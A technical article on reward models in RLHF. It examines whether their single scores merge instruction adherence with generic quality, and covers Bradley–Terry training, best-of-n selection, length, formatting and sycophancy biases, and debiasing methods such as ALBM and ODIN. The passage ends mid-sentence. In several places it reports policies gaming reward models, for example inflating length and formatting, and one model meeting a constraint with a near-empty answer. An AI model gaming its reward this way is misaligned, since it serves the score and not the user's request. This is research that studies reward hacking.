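# Separating instruction adherence from generic quality in reward models

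## What a reward model scores, and what it may be merging

A reward model, usually a language model with a small change to its last layer, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. A higher number means the model predicts that the people or AI judges it learned from would like the response more. Developers use these numbers in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. The best-known method that uses them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

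A user who asks for a two-sentence explanation of inflation wants the response to explain inflation, be two sentences long, and presumably read well. A reward model gives the response a single score, which can go up for any of these reasons without showing which.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential example, InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

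To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e$ raised to a score gives

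$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$. The score is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside it is the reward gap, which is the score of one response minus the score of another to the same prompt. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the judge prefers $y_1$, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

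Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

and the training program lowers its average over the dataset. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a useful way to think about it: a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the reward gap as the predictor.

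In the usual design, the network takes the prompt and response as one sequence, and a small linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into the score. The prompt is therefore always available to the model, but training may not teach the model to use it.

The scores also have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to the scores of both responses doesn't change the gap between them, so it doesn't change the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero themselves, so they shifted the scores to make answers written by their contractors average 0.

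### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In its basic form, the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximized is the average of

$$r_\theta(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

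where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from that starting point. They added the penalty because a policy that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy alone. The system samples $n$ responses to one prompt, scores them as $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and returns the one with the highest score:

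$$\arg\max_{j\in\{1,\dots,n\}} r_j .$$

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, tried 113 of them this way with 16 candidates per prompt.

Developers also filter training data by score. In rejection sampling, they generate several responses per prompt, keep the best, and fine-tune a model on them. They can keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall, and the two methods can select different data. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses each, the first method keeps one response per prompt, while taking the top five overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

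The second way requires comparing scores across prompts, which the loss leaves undefined. *Poolwise* (2026), an evaluation of reward models for selection across prompts, tested 17 released reward models on 356 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings. All 17 gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, though the human helpfulness ratings barely differed between the halves. Substantial score differences remained even when one generic prompt replaced all the real ones, so at least part of the difference must come from the responses themselves. A filter that keeps the top scores overall would disproportionately remove responses to long prompts, which presumably have the most conditions to meet.

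Large-scale training no longer relies only on reward models of this type. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports that also describe using written rubrics, language models as judges, and programs that check the output. It still describes preference-based reward models as broadly applicable but potentially opaque.

### Constraints, requests and generic quality

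A user's prompt usually contains a task and conditions the response must meet. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls these the request and the constraints. In the inflation example, the explanation is the request and the two-sentence limit is a constraint. Adherence means fulfilling the request and meeting the constraints. Generic quality is whatever makes a response look good regardless of the prompt, such as fluency, detail, a pleasant tone and tidy formatting.

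Each of these can fail while the others succeed. One prompt in the benchmark by Malik and colleagues asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four candidate responses trace the word to the Greek *politikos*, but only one meets the emoji condition. Another prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong responses are written well enough, but they discuss the bomb's effects on postwar diplomacy, on the environment and on American public opinion instead.

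A response can also meet its constraint and do almost nothing else. Yoon and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V4 Pro a request on its own, and three AI judges rated its answer 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they added the condition that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That satisfies the condition, and the judges gave it 2.00. (Yoon and colleagues call what the judges rated "response quality". It measures how well a response answers the request, so it belongs under adherence here and not under generic quality.)

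The distinction between adherence and generic quality predates these benchmarks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) defined instruction following as parsing an open-ended instruction correctly and adhering to its requirements, and distinguished it from superficial qualities such as an engaging tone. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the paper's pairs. Agreement was 66% and 63% on two earlier datasets of general preferences, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that difference arises because Zeng and colleagues discarded or rewrote any pair without an objectively better answer. Still, it suggests that people can judge adherence fairly reliably when asked about it specifically.

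The InstructGPT labeling form had separate fields for a response's overall quality (on a scale from 1 to 7), whether it failed to follow the instruction, and whether it satisfied the stated constraint. The reward model's loss used none of these fields, only the rankings.

The distinction often makes no practical difference, because adherence and generic quality rise together. If someone asks how test cricket differs from one-day cricket, a paragraph on the number of innings helps answer the question and also makes the response look thorough to a reader who never saw the question. Removing the effect of detail from a score will therefore remove some adherence too. Accuracy also contributes to both, since a statement's truth doesn't depend on the prompt, but the statement must be relevant to answer the question.

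Instruction adherence and generic quality conflict when the prompt asks for less than a good-looking response normally contains. A long, well-organized reply to a request for two sentences has high generic quality but breaks the length constraint. The same conflict occurs when a user wants a blunt answer, a rough draft or plain text without headings.

Refusals create a different kind of conflict. One prompt in the benchmark by Malik and colleagues asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct response under the benchmark's safety rules declines, and the three wrong ones supply instructions. The refusal is short and plain, and it scores badly on adherence as defined above because it does not do what the user asked. It is correct because of a judgment about harm, which is separate from both adherence and polish. A reward model that rewarded only adherence would therefore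 get this case wrong, even if it measured adherence perfectly.

### Why the loss permits merging

Take the extreme case of a reward model that ignores the prompt altogether, so that its score is some function $g(y)$ of the response alone. Its loss on a pair is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,g(y_r)-g(y_c)}\big).$$

The prompt $x$ has dropped out. Any $g$ that puts winners above losers will bring this number down.

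Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why ordinary data does little to prevent this. Possible responses vastly outnumber the examples in any dataset, so the two responses in a training example typically appear in no other example. The loss falls as the gap between their scores grows, and that gap can grow even if the model ignores the prompt. Mao and colleagues divide a score into the prompt-free reward, which stays the same under every prompt, and the prompt-related reward, which is the remainder.

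Data would rule the shortcut out if the same two responses appeared under two prompts and the winner under one prompt was the loser under the other. A model that ignores the prompt must give the pair the same gap $d$ both times, for a total loss of $\log(1+e^{-d})+\log(1+e^{d})$. The minimum is 1.39, at $d=0$, which is no better than guessing on both. To do better, the model has to use the prompt. Pairs like that almost never occur unless somebody builds them. Ranking four to nine responses per prompt, as the InstructGPT team did, doesn't supply them either, because each response is compared with others only under the same prompt.

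A falling loss is not evidence that a reward model uses the prompt, because learning which kinds of responses tend to win would also lower the loss. Response length is the best-known feature a model could learn this way. This doesn't prove that trained reward models ignore the prompt. Some pairs differ mainly in whether the response does what the user asked, and on those pairs a model that uses the prompt has an advantage, especially on examples outside the training set.

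Merging can also happen in a model whose scores depend fully on the prompt. Suppose the reward gap is a weighted sum, $w_a a + w_p p$, where $a$ is the winner's lead in adherence and $p$ is its lead in polish. If the winner of every training pair leads by the same amount in both, then $a=p$ and the gap is $(w_a+w_p)\,a$. The data then determine the sum of the weights but not how it is split between them, so putting the whole sum on adherence gives the same loss as putting it all on polish. The same problem arises in regression when two predictors move together, and real data will show it in a milder form wherever stronger language models write responses that are both more obedient and better written.

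The choice of pairs therefore matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly argues that when rejected responses are all obviously bad, the data may teach a model coarse preferences about format or refusal but leave out subtler ones about truth. Pairs are informative when one response follows the instruction better and the other is more polished. To create some such pairs for their test set, Zeng and colleagues gave an instruction to a weaker model and a similar but distinct instruction to a stronger source, then paired the outputs as if both were responses to the first instruction. The stronger source's output tends to read better but follows the wrong instruction.

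### A constructed example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the effect of using a merged score. A prompt asks for an explanation in two sentences and receives four responses. A response "obeys" if it gives the explanation and keeps to the limit.

| Response | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Obeys | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Following the instruction adds 0.6 to the score and polish adds 1.2, each regardless of the other. In real scores, the two effects may not be additive.

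The reward model responds to adherence. When two responses are both plain or both polished, it scores the one that follows the instruction 0.6 higher, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means a 65% chance that this response wins. The model would therefore get a perfect mark on a test that used only pairs of equal polish. But it gives 1.6 to the polished response that violates the instruction and 1.0 to the plain one that follows it, so it ranks the wrong response higher with the same 65% confidence. Four of the six possible pairs compare a response that follows the instruction with one that doesn't, and the model ranks three of those four correctly.

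The harm this does in best-of-n selection depends on the candidates. If all four responses are available, the system returns the one that is both obedient and polished, and nobody notices a problem. If the system instead draws four candidates at random, each with a 50% chance of obeying and an independent 50% chance of being polished, it returns an obedient response 74% of the time. Selecting on adherence alone would raise this to 94%, failing only when no candidate obeys. Under these assumptions, drawing more candidates solves most of the problem, because a large pool nearly always contains a response that is both obedient and polished.

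If following an instruction makes a response less polished, sampling more candidates can make the system less likely to return an obedient one. A two-sentence limit, for example, leaves little room for headings, examples and a friendly closing line. If each candidate is equally likely to be obedient and plain or disobedient and polished, a system that picks the most polished candidate returns an obedient response only when every candidate is obedient. This happens 6% of the time with four candidates and about once in 65,000 with sixteen.

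Reinforcement learning also favors the polished, disobedient response over the plain, obedient one. The policy that maximizes the objective given earlier multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.2$, the reward difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the polished response against the plain one by $e^{0.6/0.2}$, or about 20.

Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. If the people who ranked the training responses would choose the polished answer that is longer than two sentences, then scoring it 1.6 against 1.0 accurately predicts their choice. The scores are wrong only if they are meant to show which response did as the user asked.

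## The case for keeping one score

A defender of the single score can argue that merging adherence with generic quality is not a fault. When people compare two responses to a request for a two-sentence explanation of inflation, they choose between whole responses, and whether each kept to two sentences is one factor in their choice. A reward model that predicts such choices well already gives adherence roughly the weight people give it. Splitting the score risks replacing people's weights with ones chosen by a developer.

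### Whole judgments and trade-offs

People can judge whole responses fairly consistently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each of about 40,000 pairs of responses on a six-point scale and briefly explain their choice. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This somewhat overstates how much the annotators agreed, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely.

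People seem to weigh adherence along with other things. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which covers an earlier dataset in the same series, reports that a language model assigned 77.5% of annotators' reasons to the helpfulness category, whose keywords include "instruction".

Stated reasons may not be what moves people, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked at the ratings themselves. Their data cover 29,347 responses that 1,396 people rated on a 100-point scale. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length went with 5.6 more points, and one standard deviation more similarity to the prompt went with 3.7 more. (The similarity measure compares text embeddings, so it can detect a response that wanders off topic but not one that breaks a word limit.)

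Separate scores also have to be combined eventually, since best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both have to favor some responses over others. If one response keeps the limit and another is clearer, choosing between them means treating one quality as more important than the other. That relative importance can be set by accident. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines training in which a language model judges each criterion on a list and a program adds up the results. Even when the judge correctly tells satisfied criteria from unsatisfied ones and all weights are equal, the gap between its scores for the two can be larger on some criteria than on others, and those criteria then count for more.

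The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares training on a sum of per-criterion scores with training on an overall grade, using medical questions and the same criteria for both. After 200 training steps, the sum gave the higher raw score on the benchmark HealthBench Professional, 68.3 against 64.1, but the lower score after adjustment for length, 44.6 against 53.5. The model trained on the sum wrote answers about twice as long. One explanation the report offers is that a sum rewards every additional point an answer makes, while an overall grade eventually stops rising. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also found that scoring criteria separately had no consistent advantage over holistic rubrics in bringing a judge closer to human ratings.

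These results favor ending with an overall judgment, but the KMed judge had the full list of criteria. A developer could likewise measure adherence separately and then decide how much it should count. Adherence and general quality have to be weighed against each other, but a model doesn't have to learn how to weigh them from comparisons that don't include reasons.

### When length is part of the answer

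Critics usually complain that reward models favor long responses, but people often favor them too, sometimes with good reason. A training plan for a first marathon, for example, needs space. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that human preferences may depend on length and that some users explicitly ask for detail.

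Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to work out what length contributes. They assume that the quality of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$, in the eyes of a judge $e$, has two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x).$$

$D_e$ is *desirability*, the probability that the judge accepts the response. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition not on length. $H_e$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy. On this account, length matters because longer responses tend to contain more information.

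Hu and colleagues used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge chooses between a model's response and a reference response. GPT-4 wrote both responses and judged them, so its ordinary responses have a win rate of 50% by construction. The researchers first varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Biased, illogical and toxic responses won far less than 50% of the time, and logical ones won more often. Pasting together three copies of the ordinary response also lowered the win rate, so the judge wasn't just rewarding word count.

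Hu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed responses, without any instruction that would change desirability. The concise ones won 16% of the time and the detailed ones 66%. Twenty-five human evaluators who work with language models gave similar results, 11% and 62%. A widely used statistical correction for length raised the concise responses' win rate to 35%, much further from the human figure. Ten released reward models all scored the detailed responses highest and the concise ones lowest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but the human evaluators ranked the responses in the same order.

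The preference for length has a limit. GPT-4's responses of 600 to 800 words won 71% of comparisons with the ordinary responses, but those of 800 to 1,000 words won 67%.

The experiments show that desirability and information mass both matter, but not that they simply add up. This division also differs from the one between adherence and generic quality. Desirability includes relevance to the question, but also the absence of toxic language, which a reader can usually check without seeing the prompt. Information mass improves an answer only when the prompt allows for it. When one prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, the GPT-4 judge chose a long, redundant answer, while people chose the shorter one.

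Hu and colleagues treat length as a confounder and recommend comparing responses with references of similar length. When they did so, people chose the concise responses 30% of the time, up from 11%. The difference in length therefore caused much of the original penalty, but not all of it.

### ALBM: a length weight that depends on the prompt

If length deserves weight under some prompts and not others, a reward model needs a way to vary that weight. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built one called ALBM, short for Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation. It places three small output layers on a shared language model. One gives a quality reward $q(x,y)$, one gives a length reward $\ell(x,y)$, and one estimates from the prompt how much length should matter, $p(x)$. The final score is

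$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+p(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the same $p(x)$, so the reward gap between them is $\Delta q+p(x)\,\Delta\ell$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses. Suppose the longer response scores 0.3 lower on quality reward and 1 higher on length reward. The shorter response then has the higher total reward by 0.2 when $p(x)=0.1$, and the longer one has the higher total by 0.5 when $p(x)=0.8$.

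The training loss has four terms. The main one is the Bradley–Terry loss on the combined score. A further term applies the same loss to the quality and length rewards individually, so that each learns to predict preferences. To make the two specialize, Bu and colleagues add

$$\big|\rho(q,L)\big|-\rho(\ell,L),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch. Lowering this quantity pushes the quality reward's correlation with length toward zero and the length reward's toward one. The last term penalizes overlap between the weights of the two layers. Nobody labels prompts as needing long or short answers; the model has to infer $p(x)$ from which responses won.

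The main experiment used WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open-domain questions. Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with a plain reward model and two earlier debiasing methods: Bal, which balances the training pairs by length, and Odin, which learns a length reward and discards it. They also trained a policy with each reward model and used GPT-4o to compare each policy's responses with those of the policy trained on the plain reward model.

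| Reward model | Accuracy on human choices | Correlation of score with length | Policy wins / losses against plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.2% | 0.51 | – |
| Bal | 59.1% | −0.11 | 25% / 45% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 37% / 28% |

Both earlier methods also lowered accuracy on two other datasets and with two other base models, though by less than half a point on one dataset. ALBM was more accurate than both in all five settings, but it beat the plain reward model in only two. The evidence that uniformly removing the effect of length lowers accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that ALBM fixes the problem.

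Even the loss of accuracy is ambiguous, because accuracy here measures agreement with human choices. If the annotators favored long answers for bad reasons, a reward model without that bias would also match their choices less often. Bu and colleagues report separate results for "length-sensitive" data, but they put a pair in that group whenever the longer response won, which doesn't show that the prompt called for length. A more useful test used four advice forums, and ALBM's reliance on length followed the human pattern across the forums more closely than Odin's did.

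Another experiment showed a harm that doesn't depend on raters' tastes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a fixed penalty per token. Its responses got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

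### What better data should achieve

An ordinary reward model also receives the prompt, so it could in principle learn what ALBM's extra layers are meant to learn. The single-score view can therefore be tested. If it is right, one score trained with the usual loss on better and more varied comparisons should come to track adherence without any change to the model's structure.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Wang and colleagues collected comparisons that cover science, code and 13 languages besides English. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the previous best. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognize the better content under different styles. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained single-score models on a much larger set of 26 million curated pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has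 the more elaborate style, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.5%, against 49.3% for its predecessor. In the precise-instruction category of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, the score rose from 42.5% to 66.2%.

The model's 66.2% on precise instructions was still its lowest score among the benchmark's six categories. The same data helped other base models far less. An equally large model built on Qwen3 reached only 49.1%, and the five smaller models scored between 40% and 46%, so the data can't fully explain the 66.2%.

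In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the model Liu and colleagues started from. Better labels helped. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good response to that particular prompt needed, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other checking tools. The final model gives one score, but its training labels improved when people had criteria to judge by, which is some evidence against the idea that people simply judge responses as a whole.

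Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested the effect of scale using 15 million comparisons based on votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Errors fell steadily with more data on the test set by Zeng and colleagues, which includes polished answers to the wrong instruction. Early in training, the model chose correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer response had won and 57% of those where the shorter had won. Accuracy then held steady on the first group and slowly improved on the second. The models relied on length more than the human voters did, but this gap shrank with scale.

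Accuracy on checkable constraints improved less. After further training on three standard preference datasets, the 72-billion-parameter models picked the response that met the constraints 64% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Developers can also change how much each comparison counts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) observes that surface cues predict the winner in a common preference dataset. It weights each training pair individually and retrains the same kind of single-score model to rely less on those cues.

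### Where the argument turns against itself

The defense of length works only if the reward model uses the prompt. Suppose 90% of prompts call for detail, so the longer response wins, and the other 10% ask for brevity, so the shorter one wins. A reward model that ignores the prompt minimizes its loss by scoring the longer response higher by $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. It then predicts 90% of the choices correctly but gets every request for brevity wrong. Training on ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would not change this gap.

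Real ratings contain the information needed to do better. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was longer, and less to people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. But an ordinary comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred one response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry models therefore rely on patterns across the whole dataset and suit only surface qualities that matter everywhere, such as style and detail. The gains Liu and colleagues report on precise instructions suggest that this claim is too strong, though it may well be true of models trained on less carefully prepared data.

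*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) roughly estimates how much signal is lost when a judgment leaves out its reasons. In its informal analysis, if a holistic judgment weighs $K$ criteria equally, the signal about each one shrinks on the order of $1/K^2$. With ten criteria, the signal would be about a hundredth of what a direct comparison on that criterion provides. More data can compensate for a weak signal, but Lamparth and colleagues stress that preference data can leave the reward underdetermined whatever the sample size.

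A defender of the single score can answer that developers should collect response pairs in which adherence and polish conflict. This changes only the data, so the model can still use one score, but the defender must give up the hope that ordinary preferences will be enough.

The case for one score would be seriously weakened if a capable reward model, trained on many such pairs, still gave higher scores to polished responses that break new kinds of constraints. It would also be much less convincing if separate scores, or a single score trained jointly with scores for individual attributes, did clearly better on those conflicts with the same data and base model, and no worse elsewhere. Scores that barely change when a wrong prompt replaces the right one would weaken the defense of length in particular.

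The premise that people prefer the response that best follows the prompt could also fail. If people regularly preferred one response overall but said another followed the prompt better, even a perfect predictor of their preferences would be a poor measure of adherence.

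## The case for removing length and style from the score

Another view is that a single score is acceptable, but that reward models err in a few predictable ways, giving too much credit for length, lists, bold text, confident wording or flattery. Most of these are surface features, which a program can detect without the prompt. If developers can measure how much a feature adds to the score, they can subtract that amount without writing criteria for each prompt. People do sometimes want long answers, but the claim is only that reward models give length more weight than people do.

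### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models by reinforcement learning on three datasets: WebGPT, technical questions from StackExchange, and RLCD, a set of dialogues with synthetic preferences. Responses got longer on all three, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the reward increase came from length, they sorted responses into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on StackExchange, and the rest came from longer responses. The share was probably higher on StackExchange because responses there were already close to the length limit before training.

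Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only the number of tokens,

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens. Language models acting as judges compared the results with responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The last column gives the win rate for simply sampling eight responses from that earlier model and keeping the longest.

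| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| StackExchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The judges may have favored length, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight responses was longer on average than the responses from length-only training, yet won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model pushed the policy toward more descriptive text and away from padding. Without the penalty, the length formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Rewarding length therefore seems to have improved other qualities of the responses too, which makes it harder to argue that all of the reward for length is undeserved.

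### Length, confidence and agreement in newer models

Reward models have changed a lot since 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, smaller one built on the language model DeBERTa.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because a correct solution can be short or long. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually ranked it first when it was verbose. Several of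 the newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. Subtracting a standard length penalty from these newer models' scores would make their errors on this test worse.

Other biases were more consistent across models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one.

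To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model had answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models now favored the suggested wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Unlike the other biases, this one lies in how the score depends on the prompt, because the candidate answers stay the same and only the prompt changes. A correction for generic quality that removes whatever the response would earn under any prompt therefore wouldn't fix this error.

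The fifth model-wide pattern concerned the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with the median of nine others. A response that is unusually probable under one model presumably resembles that model's writing. This measure's correlation with the reward was weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Simple counts of words or symbols would not detect this pattern.

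### Formatting and the training data

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of formatting by removing a pattern from responses that contained it and checking which version scored higher, using 200 pairs for each pattern. If a pattern had no effect on a model's scores, the formatted version would score higher in about half the pairs.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
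|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, so one correction wouldn't suit all of them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to reduce several biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

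A small amount of data can make a reward model prefer lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with either feature from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when they added pairs in which only the winner had a list, amounting to 0.14% of the data. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. So little data was probably enough because the remaining pairs contained no lists, and so provided no evidence against preferring them.

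Policies also learned this preference. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and used reward models to choose the pairs. The trained policies used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had not been trained on either pattern. Repeating the process, with new responses scored each round, increased the formatting further.

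Ordinary preference data contains milder imbalances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train four reward models. A response was preferred 65.5% of the time when only it had a list-like structure, and 54.4% of the time when only it used jargon. The researchers then made pairs that differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and compared the reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people.

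The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. This is good evidence that the models overvalued these features, but the link to the training data is less clear. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon, although the data had only a slight imbalance for jargon and a larger one for structure. Some of the imbalance in structure evidently reflects what people like, so counting features in a dataset doesn't show which ones a developer should remove. The experiment with added lists is better evidence that data can cause a bias, because the researchers controlled the data.

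Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models with more data. They had GPT-4o add an unwanted feature to rejected responses, paired each result with the originally preferred response, and trained the models further on these pairs. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. The models had not favored these two features more than people did, so training them to penalize the features introduced a new error.

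### ODIN: learn the length reward, then discard it

Other remedies change the reward model itself. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, a quality reward $q$ and a length reward $\ell$. As Zhang and colleagues write out the approach, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta q+\Delta\ell)+\lambda\big(|\rho(q,L)|-\rho(\ell,L)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The terms in brackets are the batch correlations with length from ALBM's loss. Unlike ALBM, ODIN drops $\ell$ after training.

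The length output is needed during training to capture the effect of length separately from quality. Suppose two responses have equally good content and the judge picked the longer one. With $\Delta\ell=1$ and $\Delta q=0$, the model predicts that choice with 73% probability, so the quality output doesn't need to change to explain it. Removing the length output after training gives the two responses equal scores.

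Zhang and colleagues adapted this to formatting by replacing length with the number of bold words or list items. Fewer than 2% of responses in some datasets contain bold text, so many batches have none and the correlation becomes unstable, a problem that doesn't arise with length. Without a fix, the method reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 56%, but accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons also fell, from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the pairs that contain bold text, and skipping the correlation terms elsewhere, brought accuracy back to 98.0%, with a 54.5% preference for bold text. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists was worse, because it removed 57% of the data.

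### FiMi-RM: fit the shape of the bias

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but the effect of length on reward may not be linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* therefore presents FiMi-RM, a method that first estimates the shape of that effect.

Training has three stages. The first produces an ordinary reward model $r$, length bias included. In the second, a small separate network $f$ receives only the number of tokens, encoded as 32 values, and learns to produce outputs that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Since $f$ sees nothing but length, it can capture only the part of the score that length predicts. In the third stage, the reward model trains on

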